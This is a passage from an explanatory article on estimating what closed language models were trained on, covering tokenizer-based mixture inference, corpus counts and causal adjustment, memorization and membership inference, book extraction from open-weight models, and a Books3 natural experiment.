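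In principle, a researcher can correct for attenuation by using two stand-ins. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their log counts estimates the shrinkage factor. In this example the factor is 0.67, and dividing the observed slope of 0.33 by it recovers the true slope of 0.50. But public corpora overlap. RedPajama contains C4, for instance, and both draw on Common Crawl. If the two stand-ins share half of their error variance, their correlation rises to 0.83 and the corrected slope is only 0.40.

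Matters are worse if the error has a pattern, as it does when the developer filtered the text that the researcher is counting. Write *h* = *s* − *f*, where *f* is the amount of filtering on a subject in log units, and let *φ* be the slope of *f* on *s*. A positive *φ* means that the developer filtered hardest where there was most flattering text. The estimated slope is then

0.50 × (1 − *φ*).

The researcher's estimate is 0.30 if *φ* = 0.4 and 0.70 if *φ* = −0.4. The second case could happen if a quality filter mostly removed small forums on obscure subjects. If the filtering is unrelated to the stand-in's counts, *φ* is zero and the mismatch doesn't bias the estimate.

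The error can also be related to the behaviour through something else the developer did. A company that worries about flattery in medical advice might filter flattering medical text and also train its assistant to be blunt with patients. Suppose the filtering has no effect, but the extra training lowers the flattery score by 0.5 for every unit of *f*. The estimated slope is then −0.5*φ* instead of the true value of zero, which gives −0.20 when *φ* = 0.4 and +0.20 when *φ* = −0.4.

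### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

Some information about hidden corpora leaks out through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers often publish it because customers need it to estimate their costs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists public downloads for tokenizers from Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek.

Most developers build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in some training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This leaves an ordered list of merges, and the order depends on the text. Hayase and colleagues work backwards from it:

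1. Choose categories that should cover the text, such as English, French and code, and collect a sample of each.
2. Apply the published merges to the samples one at a time, and count every pair of neighbouring tokens before each merge.
3. Write down what each merge implies. If *α*ᵢ is the unknown share of category *i*, and *c*ᵢ the frequency of a pair in that category, then the pair that the algorithm merged must have a weighted total Σ *α*ᵢ*c*ᵢ at least as large as that of any other pair.
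4. Find the shares that come closest to satisfying all these inequalities. A perfect fit is usually impossible because the samples aren't the original text, so a linear program minimizes the total violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text is a mix of English and code, and that a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 2 times per thousand pairs in English and 20 in code. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times in English and 6 in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, code must make up at least 67% of the text. If it also merged a pair with frequencies of 12 in English and 4 in code before a pair with 3 in English and 8 in code, code can make up at most 69%. A real merge list has tens of thousands of entries, which together can narrow the possible shares to a very small range.

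Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because the vocabularies overlap. Random guessing would be off by about 20 points. The samples have to be the same kind of text as the training data, though. When the researchers used Wikipedia to represent languages in tokenizers trained on general web text, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

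Estimates based on commercial tokenizers suggest that code made up 63% of the tokenizer training text for GPT-3.5 and 58% for the first two generations of Claude, and that 39% of the text for GPT-4o was in languages other than English. Anthropic didn't publish the tokenizer for Claude 3, so this method can't be applied to it.

The main limitation is that developers can train the tokenizer and the model on different text. For LLaMA's tokenizer, the method estimates 23% books and 11% web pages, but Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because books have a more standard vocabulary. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so most of its merge list is evidence about OpenAI's text.

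Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, try to get finer detail from the same source by estimating the frequency of individual tokens. Tokens from early merges tend to be more common, and the curve relating a token's position to its frequency has a similar shape in very different corpora. Their method fits several such curves to known corpora and takes a weighted average of the predictions. On the tokenizer of SmolLM, whose training text is public, the average relative error was about 5.7%, compared with 8 to 11% for copying the frequency found at the same position in another corpus. The team can't check the estimates for ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, whose corpora are hidden.

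Rare tokens can also help identify the developer's data. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* that an unusual string becomes a token only if it was frequent enough in the tokenizer's text, so a vocabulary with many of the odd strings from one dataset suggests that the developer used that dataset. This form of membership inference gives better evidence of whether a source was present than of how much of it the model was trained on.

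Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate the mixture from the model's output instead of its tokenizer. They generate text with neutral prompts, sort it into categories with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known confusions. Accuracy, measured as the percentage overlap between the estimated and true mixtures, is about 95% for LLaMA with six broad categories, 62 to 66% for models trained on the Pile with 17 categories, and 30% for a code model with 87 programming languages. Treating C4 and the rest of Common Crawl as separate categories lowered the LLaMA figure to 42%.

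Even a high score can be worse than a trivial guess. The method scores 89% on OLMo 2, but guessing that everything is web text would score 95.5%, because web pages make up that share of the mixture. A more encouraging test used small models with toxic text in 5, 10 or 20% of their training tokens. The method estimated 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7%, which ranks the models correctly and overstates each share by 2 to 3 percentage points. But Luo and colleagues warn that post-training may distort the output, and most closed models are available only after post-training.

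All these methods recover token frequencies or the shares of large categories. A researcher who knows that 58% of a tokenizer's training text was code still can't tell how many replies in the model's corpus flatter a poem's author.

### Which counts are likely to carry over

The frequencies of common words and well-known entities are probably the safest statistics to take from a stand-in. Thousands of unrelated sites mention France or Shakespeare, so no single filter, licence or opt-out changes the total much. Chance also has little effect on large counts. If documents are drawn independently, a count of 10,000 varies by about 1% between two samples of the same web, compared with about 30% for a count of 10. The stand-in still needs roughly the right mixture of sources, even for common words, because English function words are much rarer in code.

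Counts for rare topics are less stable than those percentages suggest, because documents on a rare topic tend to cluster on a few sites. If half the discussion of a topic is on one forum, excluding that forum halves the count.

Text about AI is a further problem because it has grown so quickly. RedPajama's web snapshots run to a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so the replica contains web pages about chatbots that LLaMA's older snapshots can't have. For current models, an old replica undercounts recent text instead. Motif 3's developers collected text up to March 2026, but almost anything recent will have a count at or near zero in a corpus as old as the Pile. Developers also have more reason to add or remove text about AI than text about gardening, and an outsider can't tell which they did.

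## What counts in a corpus can and cannot explain

Even with the right counts, the argument depends on the premises of association and no confounding. Most tests of these premises concern skills and facts, because answers to sums and quiz questions are easy to mark.

### Arithmetic and ciphers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training text. They used GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all of which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They counted the numbers in the Pile itself, so their results don't depend on how closely a replica resembles the training corpus. The questions had the form "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. The researchers ranked the first numbers by frequency and subtracted accuracy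 on the rarest tenth from accuracy on the most common tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. The gap disappeared only on a very easy task, converting decades to years, which just requires adding a zero. GPT-J did this almost perfectly with eight examples.

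The association is strong, but Razeghi and colleagues say that they aren't making a causal claim and may have missed confounders. An obvious possibility is difficulty. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so even a model that had learned the rules of arithmetic might make fewer mistakes with 20 than with 87. Size can't explain why GPT-J did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23. But 24 appears in the times tables and 23 doesn't, so worked multiplications may have helped the model, rather than mentions of the number.

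*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) controlled for difficulty by comparing tasks that need the same procedure. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose corpora are hidden, and took most of its counts from C4. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A general difficulty with counting letters would not produce that pattern. The most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which web forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 scored under 3% on each of the other 22 shifts.

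A comparison of sorting tasks is almost as convincing:

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

GPT-4 did worse at sorting backwards only where the backward version is rare. If sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4 should have done worse with descending numbers too.

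GPT-4 decoded only about half of the sentences encoded with a shift of 13, which doesn't fit the theory, since that shift is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, perhaps with fewer forums and more articles that explain ciphers. The way they counted could also be the problem. They counted documents that mention a shift, whether or not the document shows any encoded text, but an article that works through an example probably teaches a model more than a forum post with an undeciphered spoiler. When the training corpus is hidden, nobody can tell whether a prediction failed because the substitute corpus was too different, the count was poor or the theory was wrong. This makes the theory hard to refute, so its successful predictions support it less.

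They also left the effects of post-training for later work. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on such tasks, but it was still more accurate on common variants than on rare ones, and needed less reasoning for the common ones. The association therefore persisted after a large change in post-training, at least in this 2024 model.

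### Which verbs go with which word order

English speakers say "she gave the library the books" but not "she donated the library the books". One theory of how people learn this, statistical preemption, is that they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where the other order would have worked, and conclude that the other order is wrong. A rival theory, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in a new one. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 14 language models to see which theory fits them better.

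The researchers parsed a corpus and counted how often each of 120 verbs appeared in the usual construction (*c*) and the unusual one (*u*). The preemption score is (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *u* + 2), so a verb with 97 usual and 1 unusual occurrences scores 0.98. They then measured how much higher each model's surprisal, in bits per word, was for the unusual construction than for the usual one.

Guo and colleagues searched Dolma for OLMo and used the Pile as a "proxy" for the other 13 models. The Pile is the actual training corpus for six of those, the Pythia models, but only a stand-in for the four GPT-2 and three LLaMA-2 models. The researchers write at one point that the training distribution of their models is fully known, which is true of only half of them. The stand-in is probably good enough for this purpose, since scores from Dolma and the Pile correlate at 0.94, as one would expect for common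 verbs. However, agreement between two public corpora can't prove that either matches Meta's training corpus.

To deal with confounding, Guo and colleagues picked 20 verbs that have a dominant competing construction and 20 that don't, and matched the groups on overall frequency, concreteness and three other properties. OLMo found the unusual construction more surprising by 2.30 bits per word for verbs with a competitor and by 0.88 for the rest. Since both groups are equally frequent, entrenchment can't explain the difference, but meaning might. Verbs with similar meanings tend to take the same constructions, so a model could learn about "donate" partly from its neighbours. In that case, removing the sentences with "donate" might change little. Guo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule this out. Their citation for the matched design leads to an unrelated study of attention, which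 makes the design harder to check against its source.

In their one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences that tripled the frequency of the usual construction for ten verbs. Across five seeds, this raised the model's surprisal at the unusual construction by an average of 0.73 bits per word, compared with 0.03 for control verbs. GPT-2's unreleased training corpus doesn't matter here because the researchers know exactly what they added. The result shows that these frequencies can affect a small model's preferences during fine-tuning, though they might have a different effect in pretraining.

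### How a gap can appear without an effect

A count can be strongly associated with a model's accuracy even if the count has no effect. Suppose a researcher asks a model one question about each of 100 famous and 100 obscure people, and for each person counts the documents in the corpus that mention both the person and the right answer. The count is high for 80 of the famous people and 20 of the obscure ones. Suppose also that the developer fine-tuned the model on quiz questions, mostly about famous people, and that this alone determines its accuracy. The model answers 90% of questions about famous people correctly and 30% of those about obscure people, whatever the count. It therefore answers 78% of the high-count questions correctly, but only 42% of the low-count ones.

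| | High count | Low count |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 72 of 80 correct | 18 of 20 correct |
| Obscure | 6 of 20 correct | 24 of 80 correct |
| All | 78 of 100 correct | 42 of 100 correct |

The gap is 36 points in the bottom row and zero in every other row. High counts correlate with correct answers only because most people with high counts are famous.

The backdoor formula removes this kind of bias. Let *X* be the count, *Y* a correct answer and *Z* the confounder, here fame. Then

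P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ_*z* P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*).

"do(*X*)" means that someone sets the count to a given value rather than observing it. The formula weights the accuracy within each group by the group's share of all 200 people, not by its share of the people with high counts. For a high count this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%, and for a low count it gives the same 60%, so the estimated effect is zero.

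The correction needs a good measure of the confounder. Suppose the researcher has no direct measure of fame and sorts people by the length of their Wikipedia articles, which puts one famous person in five in the obscure group and one obscure person in five in the famous group. If these mistakes are unrelated to the counts, the expected figures are as follows:

| | High count | Low count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
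| Long article | 86.5% | 60.0% | 26.5 points |
| Short article | 60.0% | 33.5% | 26.5 points |

The formula now gives an effect of 26.5 points, although the true effect is still zero. Adjusting with a measure that is right 80% of the time removed only about a quarter of the bias. So "controlled for popularity" means little without some idea of how well the study measured popularity.

The formula also requires both high and low counts in every group, a condition König and colleagues call conditional positivity. If every famous person had a high count, the researcher could not observe how the model does on famous people with low counts, and the formula would be missing a value.

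### BERT and the birthplace of Barack Obama

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied the backdoor formula to real models. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanks, using counts from the text it was trained on, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. In that text, Chicago appears in the same sentence as Barack Obama more often than any other place does. If BERT completes "Barack Obama was born in ___" with "Chicago", it may be relying on how often the two names appear together and ignoring the word "born".

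The researchers began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and a missing arrow means that they assume no direct effect. In their graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together. The facts, these co-occurrence counts and the available phrasings together determine which sentences people write. The sentences make up the dataset, the dataset shapes the model, and the model and the prompt produce the answer. The researchers then used a standard algorithm to identify from the graph which variables the backdoor formula has to adjust for.

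They tested three hypotheses about what BERT does:

| Hypothesis | Behaviour | Adjusted for | Effect in BERT-base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeats the object from a sentence it saw word for word | Phrasing, fact, subject-object count | 2.95 |
| Pattern-object | Gives the object most common with the phrase, whatever the subject | Whether the full sentence appeared | 12.42 |
| Subject-object | Gives the object most common with the subject, whatever the phrase | Subject-object count, in five ranges | 18.54 |

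Matching then pairs each treated case with a similar untreated one. For the subject-object hypothesis, the treated case has the object that appears most often with the subject, and its match has the runner-up. The browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Given "Safari is a product of ___", the model in this example answers "Apple", which counts for the treated case and against its match. Given "Safari was sold to ___", it answers "Boeing", which counts for neither. After adjustment, BERT answers with the subject's most frequent object 18.54 points more often than with the runner-up.

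Apple is also the right answer to the first prompt, so BERT might give it because it learned the fact. To address this, Elazar and colleagues included prompts that change the meaning but not the type of answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". In their example, the model still answers "France". They also calculated that a model that always gave the correct answer would show an effect of only 0.23 points. These results are good evidence that BERT's answers often don't depend on the phrase. They are weaker evidence about why, because a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France but didn't account for the word "not" would give the same answer as one that relied on raw counts.

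The result holds across training runs. Over 25 versions of BERT that differ in random initialization and data order, the subject-object effect averages 17.83 points, with a standard deviation of 0.58. It is close to zero in untrained networks. The effect varies with the kind of fact, from almost nothing for a person's occupation to 58 points for a product's manufacturer.

Repeating the run can't show whether the effect is causal. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs. Their estimate depends on the untestable assumption that they observed every variable that affects both the count and the answer. They built the causal graph themselves, by discussion, and left a sensitivity analysis for later. That analysis would calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.

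With RoBERTa, a similarly designed model from Facebook, they were more cautious than most researchers who use stand-ins. They didn't analyse the released model because its full training data isn't public, and instead trained their own version on BERT's data. In this model the subject-object effect was only 5.83 points, and the pattern-object effect was 16.62. So two models trained on the same text, with the same counts, relied on those counts very differently. They suspect the cause is an extra task in BERT's training, judging whether one sentence follows another. Even a perfect copy of a closed model's corpus therefore wouldn't show which of its statistics the model uses.

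### Why dispositions are harder to explain than facts

Razeghi and colleagues had 5,000 multiplication questions for a single model, each with its own corpus count and result, so they could compare results across many counts. A disposition often has just one outcome per model. Suppose flattery makes up 1% of an assistant's training text and the assistant flatters users in 30% of conversations. These two numbers give one point on a graph, and lines of any slope can pass through it. Testing the assistant in another 10,000 conversations would measure the 30% more precisely, but it wouldn't show what the assistant would do if the 1% were 0.5%. A large count of flattering text therefore can't explain the assistant's flattery by itself, because there is no smaller count to compare it with.

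Researchers can create variation by splitting a disposition into items. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) does this with political leanings by correlating the stance of training documents on a number of policies with the model's stance on the same policies. The average correlation is 0.88. For Olmo 3, whose data is public, the correlations range from 0.91 to 0.96 at different stages of training. For the Pile, the correlation is 0.66, with a confidence interval that includes zero, because too many of the answers were invalid.

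These correlations are high for a disposition, and they make it hard to believe that the politics of the training text is irrelevant, but they don't establish what caused the model's leanings. Public opinion on a policy probably shapes web pages, example dialogues and the preferences of the people who rate answers, all in the same direction. If so, each of these datasets would correlate with the finished model even if it had no effect on it. For Olmo 3, the correlation is 0.91 between the midtraining data and the base model, and 0.96 between the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model. We can't tell from figures this close which stage produced the leanings. The interval around the 0.91 is 0.59 to 0.98, which suggests that the number of policies is small.

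A correlation across items also doesn't measure any shift that all the items share. Suppose training documents support three policies at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the model supports them at 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is 1, even though the model's rate of support is 30 points higher than the documents' on every policy. Someone who wants to know why the model leans to one side needs an explanation of those 30 points, which the correlation can't provide. The comparison of poetry and cookery threads within one training run had the same limit.

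Deciding what to count is also a problem. McCoy and colleagues could find discussions of ciphers by searching for a few fixed phrases, but they still had to check the hits by hand and throw out those about a gene called ROT2. They also tried searching for encoded words, but "rsno", which is "stop" with each letter moved back by one, matched the abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. These errors are easy to spot because it is clear whether a document discusses a shift cipher.

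Dispositions have no such fixed phrases. "What a masterpiece" can be sincere praise, sarcasm, a line from a novel or an example in an article about insincere reviewers. Two of those uses might teach a model to flatter, and the others to recognize or mock flattery. A classifier can identify stance better than a word search, but it can't show what a model learns from a page that quotes a flattering letter to condemn it. This matters less for facts. A sentence denying that Paris is the capital of Germany still adds to the count of texts that mention Paris and Germany together, and BERT seems to be sensitive to such crude counts. Nobody has comparable evidence that a tendency to flatter depends on the number of complimentary words in a corpus.

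### Comparing one model with another

The other way to get more than one outcome is to compare models, but models can differ in too many ways at once. König and colleagues point out that the mixing weights alone can have thousands of components, while few training runs are fully documented. Researchers therefore have to leave most of the recipe out of their analysis or assume that its effects take a simple form.

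Calendar time is again a confounder, and adjusting for it may be impossible. Suppose four assistants from 2022 were trained on little chatbot text and four from 2026 were trained on a lot. We can't use the backdoor formula to separate the effect of that text from the effect of newer post-training methods unless we also have at least one 2022 model trained on a lot of chatbot text or one 2026 model trained on little. Collecting more models of the same two kinds won't help.

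Comparing models within one family removes many of these differences, but it can also remove the variation in the data. The six Pythia models that Guo and colleagues tested differ in size but share a training corpus, so any count taken from that corpus is the same for all six. Comparing them can show whether flattery increases with model size, but not whether it increases with the amount of flattering text in the corpus.

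## What memorization reveals about hidden data

If a model can reproduce a page of a novel word for word, that page was almost certainly in its training data. Outsiders can therefore use memorization to learn something about a hidden corpus that they can't learn from counts in an open replica. They can also observe many outcomes from a single model by comparing its recall of thousands of texts, only some of which were in its training data.

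### Two meanings of memorization

Extractable memorization means that someone can make the model reproduce a text. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Counterfactual memorization is a comparison between models that trained on a text and models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text *x* as

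mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*].

*S* is a random subset of a dataset, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. This is a treatment effect, where the treatment is training on *x* and the outcome is the prediction of *x*. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

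Extraction tests and counterfactual memorization can give different results. Suppose that models predict 98% of the tokens in a standard copyright notice if they trained on one particular copy of it, and 97% if they didn't. Anyone can extract the notice, but the counterfactual memorization of that copy is only 0.01. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that extraction tests rely on the implicit assumption that the model could not have produced the text without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short or formulaic one.

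To estimate the counterfactual version, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, mixtures of languages and an announcement in all capitals (0.65). One news report scored 0.28. Near-identical posts about stock options scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one copy still learns the template from the others. The models went through their data 60 times, so these scores are probably much higher than they would be for a large model trained on most documents only once.

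### Extracting books from open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position they used the first 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50:

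*p* = ∏ P(token *t* | all earlier tokens in the window).

A passage counted as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model can reach it only by giving the 50 correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

To check for false positives, they ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. In the example they report in detail, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³% except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. In one recent book, it could complete only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction is therefore good evidence that a model was trained on certain words, but it doesn't show which document they came from.

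Memorization varied greatly. The table gives the share of each book in passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books, so failing to extract a book is very weak evidence that it was missing from the training data. Averages are also misleading. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also produced a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book from only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and chapter headings, which were added wherever it would otherwise have stopped.

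The result also depends on prompt length. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Extraction can confirm that a hidden corpus shares some text with Books3 when Books3 is used as a stand-in. But it mostly finds popular books and passages that appear on many websites, so the results are not a representative sample of the hidden corpus.

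### Membership inference

Since researchers can't extract most texts, they also look for weaker signs that a model was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the basic problem as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and the ability to query the model. With a language model, the simplest method is to check whether it predicts the text unusually well.

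This works poorly on text that a model saw only once. Wei, Godbole and colleagues, in *Hubble*, provide a clean test, because they trained models on a web corpus into which they had inserted passages a random number of times. They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text that the model never saw. Guessing gives 0.5. For passages from little-read books, in a model with 8 billion parameters, the simplest method scored as follows:

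| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.00 |

Other methods use more compute because they train extra models for comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied this approach to models with up to a billion parameters, but the attacks' AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

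Some earlier results looked much better because the training texts and the comparison texts differed in other ways. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used older Wikipedia articles as the training texts and articles from after the model's cutoff as the comparison. A test can separate these without measuring anything about the model, since only a recent article can describe a football match played in 2023. Differences in topic cause the same problem, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found with the open model OLMo 2.

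*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that standard tests fail to distinguish training on an exact record from training on similar text. This is a serious problem for an author trying to prove that a company used a particular file. It matters less for explaining a model's behaviour, because a model can learn to flatter just as well from a republished copy of a page as from the original.

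*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests can't prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. A convincing test needs a low false positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag a model that had not trained on the text. To measure that rate, someone would have to train the model repeatedly without the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the rest of the corpus or the money.

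Testing the model on comparison articles doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain article would still produce a model that predicts it well, but no run would produce a model that predicts the comparison articles well. The test would then give an estimated false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for that article is 50%.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version with the other name, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter. An unpublished draft is therefore not a fair comparison.

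They do accept some kinds of proof. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in each article. If it claims that an article was used for training only when the model ranks the real number among the most likely 1% of all possible numbers, its false positive rate is at most 1%. A statistical watermark in the text works similarly, but the number or watermark must be in place before the developer collects the page. They also accept the extraction of long passages, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

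Later work tries to answer the objection by changing what the test has to establish. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to limit the share of wrong identifications across a set of texts rather than prove each identification. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) generates imitations of an author's work as comparison texts, though it notes that they may differ from the originals in ways that affect the test. The imitations also wouldn't avoid the Harry Potter problem, because nobody has written about them.

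*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* has the most useful result for research on stand-ins. With OLMo 2, the evidence about a single long document was weak, but a few dozen documents were enough to support the claim that the developer had used a whole corpus. A researcher can therefore investigate whether a closed model trained on something like Books3 without proving that it trained on any particular book. This requires well-matched comparison texts that weren't in the training data, which the researcher can't confirm when the corpus is hidden.

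### Books3 as a natural experiment

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) is probably the strongest use so far of a public stand-in to study closed models. It tests whether models recall more about books that are in Books3, using a sample of 12,916 books, of which 6,349 are in Books3.

For each book, Jia and Nagaraj aimed to test 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens. Each passage contained exactly one name, which they replaced with a blank for the model to fill in. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, the missing name is Grover, a satyr. Such names are very hard to guess from the passage alone, and Jia and Nagaraj cite earlier work in which people scored 0% on similar questions. The models' average scores ranged from 4 to 16%.

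A simple comparison of books inside and outside Books3 would be confounded by popularity, since popular books are probably more likely to be in a pirated collection and are also discussed more on websites. To avoid this, Jia and Nagaraj used an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Their instrument was the share of all Books3 titles published in the same year as the book. This share varies widely by year. Nearly 14% of Books3 titles come from 2013 and 2014, and few come from the most recent years. In their sample, each additional percentage point in a year's share raises a book's chance of being in Books3 by about 7.7 percentage points. A book from 2013, which has about 7% of the titles, is therefore about 46 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than a book from a year with 1%.

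If publication year matters only through Books3, the effect follows from a division:

effect of Books3 = difference in score between years ÷ difference in the chance of being in Books3.

For example, if GPT-3.5 scores 1.3 points higher on books from 2013 than on books from the year with a 1% share, the effect is 1.3 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.8 points. Jia and Nagaraj used a regression that combines all the years in this way. The table shows their estimates and a simpler check they ran, which compares scores on books published from 2011 to 2020 with scores on all other books.

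| Model | Average score | Effect of Books3 (points) | Relative gain | Gap for 2011–2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.84 | 23% | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.31 | 21% | 2.90 |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.33 | 9% | 3.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.10 | 7% | 3.30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.04 | 7% | 2.71 |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.08 | None detected | 1.08 |

The effects were larger for less popular books. Jia and Nagaraj suggest this is because a model can learn about a famous book from reviews and summaries, whereas the full text may be its only source on an obscure one. But for books with more than 1,000 Goodreads reviews, the estimated effect was negative, a result they call puzzling.

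### Could publication year affect the scores in another way?

The estimates are valid only if publication year affects the scores solely through whether a book is in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj give the example of books from 2018 and 2022 and see no reason why the year itself should matter once popularity and quality are accounted for. But a book from 2022 has had less time to attract reviews and quotations, and some models may have finished training before it came out. The scores do fall for books published after 2020, but that fall would be expected from these other factors as well as from Books3.

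Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because the method divides it by 0.46, which more than doubles it. If books from 2013 scored half a point higher than books from the low-share year for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect would be about 1.1 points too high, which is as large as the whole estimate for Claude or Gemini. For GPT-3.5, it would take an unrelated difference of about 1.3 points to account for the whole estimate.

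Judging by the last column of the table, there may be another route. If being in Books3 raised Claude's score by 1.04 points and publication year mattered in no other way, books from 2011–2020 could score at most 1.04 points higher than the rest, even if Books3 contained every book from those years and no others. The actual gap is 2.71 points. The gap is larger than the estimated effect for all six models, though for the two GPT models the excess is small enough to be chance. This comparison seems to count against Jia and Nagaraj's result, although they present it as support. Either Books3 has a much larger effect on books from some years than from others, or publication year affects the scores in some other way.

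The negative effect for famous books supports the same conclusion, since having a book's full text is unlikely to make a model worse at remembering its characters. The effect may appear because many famous books are old. People have quoted them for decades, and they come from years with few Books3 titles, so years with more Books3 titles would look worse by comparison.

Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for the number of Goodreads reviews and ratings and for the average rating, and the estimates barely changed. But reviews show how many people discuss a book on one website, and they may be a poor guide to how much of its text appears elsewhere. The regressions also do not control for a gradual trend over time, which would have helped separate the uneven coverage of Books3 from the general effect of a book's age.

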